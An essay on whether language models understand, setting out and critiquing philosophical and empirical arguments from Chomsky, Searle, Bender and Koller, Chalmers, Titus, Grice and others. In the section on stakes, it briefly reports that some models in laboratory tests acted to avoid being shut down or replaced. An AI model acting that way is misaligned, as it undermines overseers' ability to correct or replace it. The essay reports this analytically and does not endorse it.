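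Confusing the objective with the result is the more serious mistake. A learner driver might practise only to get fewer faults on the examiner's sheet, but she learns to steer, brake and watch for cyclists. Her aim of reducing faults explains why she acquired these abilities, but it doesn't describe them. In the same way, Millière and Buckner say, a model trained only to predict text may come to translate or to solve mathematical problems. Their earlier *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same criticism of anyone who dismisses models because they "merely" perform linear algebra. By that argument, a brain couldn't reason either, since it merely moves ions across membranes.

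The appeal to later training is weaker than it looks, because reinforcement learning doesn't change the fact that these models predict tokens. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) calls current models "stochastic engines" and correctly points out that GPT-5.1 is still a token-completion model, whose "reasoning" feature runs on the same completion mechanism. But this is a fact about the form of the output, and almost any ability that can be shown in writing could be shown one token at a time. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) likewise grants that models are next-token predictors, then observes that once developers connect a model to tools, its next tokens can be actions. GeneGPT, a system that could query genetic databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, although all of them predict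 tokens.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) appeals instead to how users see a model, as something that tells jokes or gives advice. This is less convincing, because people can take advice from something regardless of what goes on inside it, as some do from horoscopes.

Exposing the fallacy doesn't show that any model reasons. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges. "It only retrieves strings" would correctly describe that machine's algorithm and count against its intelligence. Millière and Buckner say that language models differ from this machine because they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They take more seriously the suspicion that models succeed only on cases close enough to their training examples, since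 a small change of wording sometimes makes performance collapse. That suspicion concerns the algorithm, so researchers have to test it on trained models.

### Chomsky's argument of 1957

Futrell and Mahowald find a similar inference in linguistics, and call it the String Statistics Strawman. In paraphrase it runs:

1. A language is a formal system that generates grammatical sentences from structural representations.
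2. Language models, like the Markov models before them, are statistical models trained on strings of words.
3. Linguists have known since Chomsky's work of 1957 that the statistics of strings can't characterise a language in this sense.
4. Therefore language models don't model language in this sense.

A Markov model, such as the n-gram model, predicts each word from the one or few before it. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but any English speaker can tell that only "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical. The simplest Markov model estimates the probability of a word from counts:

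$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(w_{t-1}\,w_t)}{\text{count}(w_{t-1})}$$

If the training text never contains "green ideas" or "ideas green", both word pairs get a probability of zero, and so do the sentences containing them. Chomsky correctly concluded that being grammatical is different from being frequent.

The fourth step of the argument does not follow from the third. Chomsky's example shows that counts of word sequences are not enough, but a model can learn from strings without being a table of such counts. Futrell and Mahowald compare the inference to concluding that, because people learn language from sound, they can represent only patterns of sound.

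A fairly simple statistical model can already tell Chomsky's two sentences apart. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira described one that passes through a small number of hidden word classes $c$:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}) = \sum_c p(c \mid w_{t-1})\,p(w_t \mid c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a class made up mostly of nouns follows "green" with probability 0.6, and that "ideas" accounts for 0.001 of that class. Then "ideas" has a probability of 0.0006 after "green". If a class of adjectives follows "ideas" with probability 0.02, and "green" accounts for 0.001 of it, then "green" has a probability of 0.00002 after "ideas". The model therefore makes "ideas" after "green" thirty times as probable as "green" after "ideas", even if neither pair appeared in its training text. No one has to label the nouns, because training finds the classes that make the training text most probable.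 After training on newspaper text, Pereira's model made Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one.

Pereira's model does not represent phrases inside other phrases, though, and Chomsky's deeper objection was that grammar depends on such nesting. To answer that objection, researchers have to show that a model trained on strings can learn hierarchical structure.

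### The keys to the cabinet

The standard test checks subject-verb agreement after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. Experimenters compare the probabilities that the model gives to "are" and "is". These are the model's ordinary predictions, so experimenters don't have to ask it whether a sentence is grammatical.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) recounts how results changed as networks improved. In 2016 an older kind of network got subject-verb agreement right most of the time, but did worse as more distracting nouns came between subject and verb. Nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", are harder. Adding a phrase like "near the cabinets", which separates "man" from "holds", once made a model's accuracy drop sharply, and people generally did better. In a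 later comparison, a large model beat people on almost all the nested structures.

A good score could still come from a shortcut, so some researchers control the model's training data. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues in which models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb still got agreement right in new sentences where many words separated the two. Futrell and Mahowald, discussing the same work, note that earlier networks trained to turn statements into questions had learned a rule based on word order, but models that Ahuja's group trained on the same data with a different objective learned the hierarchical rule. Statistical training can evidently produce either result, so we can't determine which rule a model learned just from knowing that it was "trained on strings".

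Other experiments examine the network's internal units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, located the units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, and showed that the models' grammatical performance depends on them. Different kinds of agreement, such as "the keys are" and "these keys", used overlapping sets of units. The same was true in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar structures shared more units for subject-verb agreement. The models treat agreement as a category even though it isn't specified in the training objective. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary grammars with artificial ones based on word position. In the six models examined,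 different components handled the two kinds of grammar, and the researchers checked that these components mattered by disabling them.

These results largely refute the claim that models capture only surface statistics. Futrell and Mahowald concede that models sometimes parse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, also finds that models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical versions of two classic constructions, but thinks they may do so without explicitly encoding the syntax. All of this evidence is about grammar, however. A model or a person could make every verb agree with its subject in a nonsensical text without understanding any of it.

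### People as statistical learners

Defenders of language models often add that people also learn from statistics and still understand things, so learning that way can't rule out understanding. This symmetry argument depends on evidence that people do learn from statistics, much of which comes from infants.

Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a baby has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. For *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996), Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played 24 babies two minutes of monotone synthetic speech, made up of four nonsense words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order with no gaps. Within a word, the same syllable always came next, so the probability of "da" after "bi" was 1. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so the probability of "pa" after "ku" was about 0.33.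 The simplest Markov model estimates these same probabilities.

The researchers then played single items repeatedly and measured how long the babies listened. On average, babies listened for 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in new orders. In a harder version with another 24 babies, the comparison items had occurred in the speech but straddled a boundary between words. These babies listened for an average of 6.77 seconds to the words and 7.60 seconds to the part-words. The babies had apparently picked up the difference in two minutes. Bates and Elman immediately used the result against Chomsky's view of language learning. They noted that neural networks could already learn linguistic regularities from data, and that the usual reply had been that infants can't learn this way.

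Later work makes it less certain that the finding explains how children learn words. *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation*, a 2017 analysis that pooled many experiments, found a small effect in close variants of the original experiment and no significant effect across the wider set. Endress (2025) argues that this kind of learning works mainly on continuous streams like the one used in the laboratory, and may help predict events more than store words. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, still regard this kind of learning as a core mechanism, but stress that a learner could track infinitely many statistics and needs biases to settle on useful ones.

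In a famous 1999 study, Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds who had heard patterns such as "ga ti ti" noticed when new syllables broke the pattern, as in "wo fe wo". They took this as evidence that infants can learn abstract rules, an ability separate from statistical learning. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea in 30 laboratories and found no sign of rule learning in the 650 infants analysed. This result doesn't bear on Saffran's experiment, and babies may learn rules that listening times fail to reveal. But it weakens one argument that human learning is different in kind from statistical learning from the start.

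The evidence from adults' brains is more disputed. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) first asked 50 people to guess each next word in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast. They were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated strongly with the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, assigned to it (r = 0.79). The researchers then played the podcast to nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes on their brains. They represented each word as a list of numbers and used that list to estimate brain activity at various moments. The estimates were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began, and the researchers concluded that the brain, like the model, constantly predicts the next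 word.

*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler explanation. Neighbouring words go together, so anyone who knows that the next word is "Holmes" can guess that the current one is "Sherlock", and so can guess how the brain is responding to it. The researchers replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything, and the supposed signs of prediction still appeared, including for the podcast from the original study. The corrections that Goldstein's group had proposed didn't remove them. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion.

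Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that the brain predicts, and they point to other evidence for it, such as reading times that vary with a word's predictability. The guessing experiment is also unaffected, though it shows only that people can predict words when asked. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) recommends experiments that intervene on the process, because correlations of this kind can't establish what the brain computes.

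The symmetry argument doesn't depend on the disputed brain signals. It requires only that some people understand things partly through statistical learning, and the evidence for that is reasonably good. It doesn't follow that people only predict, even if some now describe themselves as language models. It also doesn't follow that models understand, since a weather-forecasting program learns from statistics too, and few people think it understands rain.

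### Titus's rival explanation

The philosopher Lisa Titus has the best reply to this argument. *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (Titus, 2024) proposes the Functioning Criterion as a necessary condition for understanding meaning. We must be able to explain what the system does by appeal to the meanings of its internal states and the relations between those meanings. Titus allows, for the sake of argument, that only formal properties, such as patterns of activation, strictly drive the system. She therefore already grants what the calculator example shows, so pointing out that a system has several levels of description doesn't answer her argument.

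Titus's rival explanation is the Statistical Hypothesis. People use words systematically to mean things, so a word's placement correlates closely with its meaning. A model that tracks only placement will therefore produce text that looks meaningful without using meaning. She distinguishes carrying information from functioning to represent it. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information.

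Titus's main example is the "Linda" problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1983. People who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 Sudeep Bhatia showed that three word-vector models, which represent words as points in a space based on the words they appear near, give the same answer. When he averaged the vectors for the words in the description, the result lay closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". Bhatia suggested that something similar might underlie human judgement. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's occur more often near the word "feminist", so a system could make the human mistake without any grasp of what a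 feminist is.

Titus extends the explanation to GPT-3 and ChatGPT. A model can summarise an article by picking up signposts such as "I will argue that". Training on human preferences doubled the truthfulness score of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but nearly all of the gain came from uninformative replies such as "I have no comment". She also answers the symmetry argument. People who notice that tables go with chairs are responding to the objects, while a text model responds to the words. If understanding were only a matter of tracking words, we would have to say that people lack much of the contact with the world that they seem to have.

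Titus thinks her hypothesis should be the default because it is simpler, but she doesn't claim to have proved it. For evidence to count against it, she says, researchers would have to propose a causal model in terms of meaning, find matching states inside the network, change them and get the predicted effects. They would also have to show that this model explains the network better than one built from word statistics. She discounts one such study, of BERT, because the researchers had already trained BERT further on labelled examples of the structure they then found.

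The Statistical Hypothesis becomes vague beyond word vectors. For the Linda problem, Titus can say which statistic explains the result. For a model that answers a question about a document nobody has seen before, she would have to say which patterns of words, combined by what procedure, yield the answer. If she means simple co-occurrence, as her claim to simplicity requires, the hypothesis is testable, and the agreement experiments already show that it is false for grammar. If she means any procedure that gets the probabilities right, a procedure that uses meaning would also qualify, so the hypothesis would no longer be an alternative to the view that models use meaning.

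Titus also bases her default view on how models are trained. She considers it most straightforward to suppose that they track word statistics, because those matter directly for prediction. This comes close to the redescription fallacy, although she offers it as a presumption that evidence could overturn. Some evidence now counts against it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found internal categories that play a causal role and that nobody had trained the models to have, which is the kind of result Titus found missing. These categories are grammatical, however, so they don't refute her claims about meaning. Experiments on whether models track the state of a board game or a map come closer to doing so.

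Training has also changed. Titus quotes OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Programs that check answers now provide one for mathematics and code, and scychan's blog post *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) says that half of Grok 4's training computation went to reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers puts more pressure on a model to learn a procedure that depends on what a problem means, but it could also reward a good shortcut.

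The two explanations can lead to different predictions about the doctor's model. Suppose she records a fever, a stiff neck and an aversion to light in her notes, then adds that the man is an actor rehearsing the part of a patient. Simple word association would still produce the answer "meningitis". An answer that the man needs no treatment would be some evidence against the narrow Statistical Hypothesis, though the training data may have contained similar stories. The evidence would be much stronger if a researcher found an internal state marking the symptoms as pretended, reversed it, and saw the model's answers about treatment, infection and whom to call all change to fit a real illness.

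## The view that understanding needs more than prediction

Suppose the doctor's model passes both parts of the test with the actor and then answers correctly about every patient described to it. Titus's Statistical Hypothesis, on which a model tracks only the placement of words, would then look false. Many philosophers and linguists would still deny that the model understood the case. Some would say that the word "meningitis" means nothing to the model, and others that the model has had no contact with patients or has never felt ill. Someone might also object that the model wasn't really telling the doctor anything, or that it loses nothing if the patient dies.

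A person who says "it doesn't *really* understand" may have only one of these complaints in mind, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle aimed his best-known argument at programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because Schank's group had given it general information about restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories.

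In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People pass in a second batch and then a third, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain ones back. Unknown to him, the batches are information about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories just as well, but he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the Chinese either.

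He later gave the argument in steps, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* discusses as his "derivation from axioms". In paraphrase:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their shapes.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Handling symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them content.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

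The room supports step 3. Searle concludes only that running the right program wouldn't be enough for understanding, whatever it ran on. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he allows that something made of other materials might understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

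John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected to Searle's argument in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thinks that the process of Chinese conversation he carries out in his head does, if it meets certain other conditions. In the same way, one computer can run a chess program and a payroll program, and only one of the programs plays chess. Searle had argued that the system can't understand if the man doesn't, because the system is just a part of him. That doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, such as a kidney's weight of about 150 grams.

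Searle's better answer is that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. This shows that the systems reply lacks a positive argument. But Searle set out to prove that no program is enough for understanding, and the man's ignorance proves this only if he would notice any understanding that his work produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a case by the philosopher David Cole that casts doubt on whether he would notice. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they understood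 English, even though they did.

The room is also easy to picture only because it leaves out the scale. A language model with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A man who did one every second would need about 4,400 years to produce a single token, such as the "un" in "unhappiness". Searle finds it absurd that a person together with "bits of paper" might understand Chinese, though a letter to The New York Review of Books objects that this remark misunderstands the systems reply. Speed doesn't affect Searle's logic, but it is a reason to distrust the feeling that the idea is absurd.

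Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further and holds that language models fatally undermine the thought experiment. These models certainly don't work like the rulebook most readers imagine, which pairs one string of squiggles with another. But the thought experiment applies to whatever formal principles a program uses, so a better program can't refute it. A critic has to explain how a program's states could be about anything, and the most popular proposal is that the states need some connection with the things they stand for.

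### The octopus and the bear

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese would find that every definition leads to more symbols they can't read. Harnad proposed tying a few basic symbols to the ability to recognise things by sight or touch, and building the rest from those. A child who can pick out horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

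In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the idea to language models in a paper that Weil's magazine profile of Bender calls "the octopus paper". Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it gets by with something like "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

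Their argument rests on a definition. They treat meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

that pairs expressions $e$ in $E$ with communicative intents $i$ in $I$, the things people use those expressions to convey, which are usually about something outside language. To understand an expression is to recover $i$ from $e$. A system that learns only from text receives members of $E$ and never a pair, so they conclude that it can't learn the relation. Bender supports this in her lecture slides with the observation that babies don't learn a language from television or radio alone, because they need interaction.

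This argument has failed as a prediction about behaviour. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay that sorts the claims people make with the parrot phrase, recalls that Bender and Koller thought a model trained only on text couldn't even complete "Three plus five equals". Models have done such sums for years, and they also give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had overheard only two islanders chatting, whereas a language model has read thousands of accounts of bear attacks. But Bender and Koller could reply that the bear example was only meant to expose a gap, which remains even if a model has read so much that its answers no longer reveal it. Mawhorter, a computer scientist, illustrates the gap with a real parrot that has memorised a script about investment banking. The states that shape what the parrot says next don't correlate with any stocks or bank accounts.

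*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2023) gives the most thorough reply to the grounding argument, which holds that language models lack genuine thought because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. Chalmers disputes the premise that genuine thought requires senses. He describes a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images, but judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, so he takes such a being to be possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it is not.

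He then looks for one. He considers whether all concepts are made partly of sensory material, and whether all thought depends on relations to the environment or on the body. In each case he finds it plausible that *some* thought is like this, but much less plausible that all thought is, which is what the argument needs. The concept of red may well depend on sight, but it is hard to see why the concept of two would.

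A being that also receives and sends text could think about more than numbers. Chalmers argues that if it reads enough sentences about Barack Obama, it can think about Obama, much as people who know him only from newspapers can. Obama is one of the causes of those sentences, so the community of writers connects the reader to him. Such a being would still have only a partial grasp of "red" or "painful". On this view, a model in the doctor's case could understand that bacteria inflame the lining of the brain but understand "stiff neck" only through other people's descriptions.

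Chalmers says he imagines his pure thinkers as conscious. Someone who finds it obvious that they think may be responding to that consciousness, and would need a further argument to conclude that a text model without consciousness also thinks. Chalmers doesn't claim to have shown that language models think, only that a lack of senses would not rule it out.

The first premise, that models lack senses, is weaker now that many models take in images and sound. Many also act through tools, for example by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. Gyges points out in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that Bender and Koller allow a system to learn meaning if its data connect words with the world, and that leading models now train on images. So by Bender and Koller's own definition, the octopus argument no longer covers these models. An octopus that could see the islands while it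 listened to the cable would have something to connect the word "bear" with.

Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the parrots paper, grants that a model is more useful if it can look up whether a train has left, but objects that the train's position still reaches it as text, like any other prompt. Searle made much the same objection to the robot reply, which puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. If the man from the Chinese room were inside the robot, the camera's signals would reach him as more Chinese symbols. But a passenger who reads the departure board also learns about the train from text, and what matters for grounding is that the text changes when the train leaves. Similarly, the optic nerve carries only electrical pulses. Someone who accepts this and still thinks the model lacks something must mean something other than a connection to the world.

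How much the senses add is partly an empirical question, and so far the answer is less than many people expected. Chalmers notes that GPT-4 did about equally well with and without image input when OpenAI tested it on exams such as those for law school. He also cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues, in which a model that had only read about colours represented them in nearly the same arrangement as colour space. The model had learned how colours relate to one another, which is what Chalmers would expect a being without sight to know.

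### Conscious experience

Some philosophers think that understanding also requires experience. Galen Strawson imagines Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the same news broadcast in French. The same sounds reach both men, but only Jacques has the experience of taking in what the newsreader says. If understanding is something that happens in Jacques as he listens, it might be this experience, in which case a system without experience would not understand anything.

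Searle came to hold a related view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2010 he was describing the Chinese Room as proof that a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality", though the 1980 argument doesn't directly support the claim about consciousness. In his later work, he holds that a state has content of its own only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. Other philosophers argue that facts about causes and behaviour never fully determine what a thought is about, and that only experience does.

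There are reasons to doubt that the feeling of understanding is the same thing as understanding. A sleeping surgeon still understands anatomy. The feeling can also occur without the understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying. People also process some meanings without consciously noticing them. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene's group asked volunteers whether a number was larger or smaller than five. They answered faster if another number on the same side of five had just flashed up too briefly for them to see.

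A defender can correctly reply that the surgeon and the volunteers are conscious, so none of these cases shows understanding in something without experience. Experiments on people can't provide such a case. This leaves the defender with a claim about what understanding depends on, but no disagreement about what a model will do. Someone who uses "understanding" in the conscious sense can say that the doctor's model understands only if it has experiences, but would be mistaken to infer from a lack of experience that its next diagnosis is less trustworthy.

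### Intention and commitment

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning in 1957. Spots on a child's skin mean measles, but nobody means anything by them. When a person means something by an utterance, Grice thought, the speaker intends

1. the hearer to respond in some way, for example by believing something,
2. the hearer to recognise that intention, and
3. the hearer to respond at least partly because of recognising it.

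He illustrated the last condition with an example about a jealous husband. If I show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, he will reach his own conclusion whether or not he knows that I wanted him to. If I draw him a picture of the same scene, he learns nothing from it unless he sees that I intend to inform him. I mean something in Grice's sense only when I show him the drawing.

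This is the background to "stochastic parrots", the most quoted phrase in the debate. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". It argued that the text has no basis in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Readers find coherence in it because people automatically look for an intention behind any text in a language they know.

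Salvaggio notes the easy objection that the training data consist largely of people sharing thoughts with others. The reply is that the data preserve only the surface of what those people wrote. In Salvaggio's comparison, a dog can go to church but can't be Catholic. Even so, Salvaggio finds the claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, because companies now use human feedback to fit a model's text to an imagined reader.

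There is also direct evidence against that claim, at least for finished chatbots. In 2024 a group at Harvard led by Yida Chen found that a chatbot internally represented its user's apparent age, sex, education and social class, and that altering these representations changed its answers. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, often selected the rhyming word before it began the line. When they altered that internal state, the model wrote a different line to fit. So these systems represent something about the reader and about where a sentence is going. Neither result shows that a model has an intention it means the reader to recognise, as Grice requires. Grice's conditions may be too strict, though, since, read literally, they exclude much of what small children say.

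Fenoglio's argument from commitment appeals to responsibility instead of intention. On this view, a model that can't bear the consequences of being wrong makes no assertions, though its output may have the form of assertions. In a Canadian case, the responsibility fell on the company that used the chatbot. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In 2024 a tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

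*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* treats this argument as the most sophisticated of at least seven that people make under the parrot label, but objects that it shows only that models don't occupy the social role of someone who gives reasons, not that they can't reason. The objection seems right about understanding too. Nobody could have sued a medieval serf's infant daughter for breach of contract, but that had nothing to do with whether she understood her mother. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose a middle position, that chatbots make "proto-assertions", as children do before anyone can fully hold them to account for what they say.

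### What the parrot phrase means now

The phrase has spread so widely that the people who coined it have begun to explain it again. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, published a post in March 2026 titled *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she applies the phrase to language models but not to "AI systems", and presents it as a guard against "anthropomorphic traps". People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they make assumptions about the mechanism behind it, using concepts such as thought that developed to describe something else. The essay expresses doubt that this was the phrase's original purpose, though the 2021 paper does warn that fluent text misleads readers in this way.

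The discussion under the essay also quotes one of the four explaining that "parroting" means repeating smaller spans of text that are probable continuations, based on what the model has learned, and that a model isn't designed to play text back word for word. This is hard to dispute as an account of training and output, but it doesn't establish that meaning is absent. Inferring that absence directly from the account is the redescription fallacy. The claim about meaning needs the separate argument about intention.

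Bender's position has changed less. Salvaggio reports Bender's view that readers supply the meaning of a model's text when they interpret it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* says she still holds that models produce text shaped by social norms but are not themselves answerable to those norms. Salvaggio, who defends the paper, no longer uses the parrot metaphor for systems in which several agents work together, and writes instead of "stochastic flocks" in *On Flocks*.

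### Having something at stake

"The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn," the philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979, in a discussion of what it takes to understand ordinary stories. Some of his examples need only common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet", a reader has to work out that "it" is the raincoat. Language models handle such sentences easily. But Haugeland also thought that readers can follow a story about shame or betrayal only if such things can happen to them and their lives can go well or badly.

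Enactivists such as Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson trace all meaning back to the needs of living things, starting with simple organisms. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which is food only because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or die. Its needs give the sugar a significance that chemistry alone doesn't. A language model has no metabolism, and continues to exist whether its answers are right or wrong.

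Chalmers's reply applies here too. Some thought may depend on the body or on action, but the claim that all of it does is much harder to defend. There are also people who seem to care about almost nothing. In the 1980s the neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage deep in the brain who could sit for hours without doing anything or, by their own account, thinking anything. They answered questions sensibly, and their intellectual abilities were largely intact. An enactivist can answer that these patients had living bodies and learned what words mean when things still mattered to them. That answer keeps the claim that understanding must begin with concern, but gives up the claim that it needs concern to continue. Since language models learned from the writing of people who cared about a great deal, it is then unclear why secondhand concern couldn't be enough.

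Training a model does not necessarily put anything at stake for it. The "reward" in reinforcement learning is a number that determines how the weights change, and we need not assume the model cares whether it is high or low. In laboratory tests, some models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. They may have been pursuing a goal, or repeating a pattern from the many stories in which machines do this. In either case, the behaviour would not prove that shutdown was bad *for* the model.

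### Cappelen and Dever on lacks

All these arguments have the same shape. A critic names some feature F and reasons:

- whatever understands has F;
- language models lack F;
- therefore language models don't understand.

Some arguments hold that models don't understand because they lack a feature that understanding requires. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this a "game of lacks" and discuss eight versions, including grounding, embodiment, the capacity for pleasure and having interests of one's own. A defender of models can reply that models have the feature or that understanding doesn't require it. Both replies apply to the octopus argument, since current models take in images and Chalmers questions whether understanding requires senses.

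Cappelen and Dever, two philosophers of language, also run the argument in reverse. They think anyone who asks ChatGPT for the capital of France can observe that it understands the question. If whatever understands has F, it follows that ChatGPT has F. The original argument uses the same premise but concludes that the model doesn't understand because it lacks F. Choosing between the two arguments therefore depends on whether we are surer that the model lacks F or that it understands. Cappelen and Dever trust the observation. A critic will object that both sides already agree that ChatGPT answers correctly, and that calling this understanding begs the question.

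The critics also begin from a verdict about particular cases, however. Searle takes for granted that thermostats and adding machines have no beliefs, and says that any theory that denies this is therefore false. His verdict is safer because hardly anyone disputes it, while people are divided about ChatGPT. But it is of little help with a system that resembles a thermostat in some ways and a person in others. The backwards argument also works badly for some values of F. We are surer that a chatbot can't pay damages than that it understands, so if understanding required legal responsibility, it would be more sensible to conclude that the chatbot doesn't understand than that it can pay damages.

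### Which ingredients anyone could test or build

| What a model may lack | What could reveal it | Whether people could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning beyond symbol manipulation | No behaviour, on Searle's view | Not by programming, though perhaps by building something with the brain's causal powers |
| Connection to the world | Checking whether internal states change with the things themselves and guide the answers | Yes, and developers have done much of it with images, sound and tools |
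| Conscious experience | No behaviour that both sides would accept | Nobody knows |
| Communicative intention | Finding a state that represents what the reader should come to believe, and changing it | Partly, through further training |
| Commitment | Observing whether people hold the system itself to what it says | Yes, but by changing laws and customs |
| Something at stake | Behaviour for having goals, but not for minding whether they fail | Perhaps, by building systems that must maintain themselves |

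The entries for intention and stakes depend on how much a critic requires. If an intention is a state that represents a goal and steers the output towards it, researchers can look for one with the methods they used on rhymes and grammar. If it must also be conscious, the question becomes the one about experience. The same distinction applies to stakes, since a test could show that a model has goals but not that it cares about them.

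Searle accepts that behaviour is some evidence of a mind. If a robot acted just like a person, he says, we would find it rational and even irresistible to think it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing else about it. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, he thinks we would have to withdraw that judgement, even though the robot's behaviour had not changed.

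## The view that the question should be kept but restated

Searle would withdraw his judgement that the robot has a mind even though its behaviour hadn't changed, so he never used the word "mind" just to describe behaviour. People who want to keep the question about understanding begin by asking what the word "understand" is for. They agree that "real understanding or just statistics?" is badly framed, because answering it means giving a single verdict on all models and all subjects. But they think anyone who has to rely on a model will end up asking a very similar question.

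### Whom to trust and whom to learn from

People constantly depend on abilities they can't check for themselves. A passenger who boards a plane without having seen the pilot fly wants to know whether the pilot has robust competence, an ability that holds up in unfamiliar conditions. A record of past flights takes effort to collect, and because most of those flights were routine, it may not distinguish a robust ability from a fragile one.

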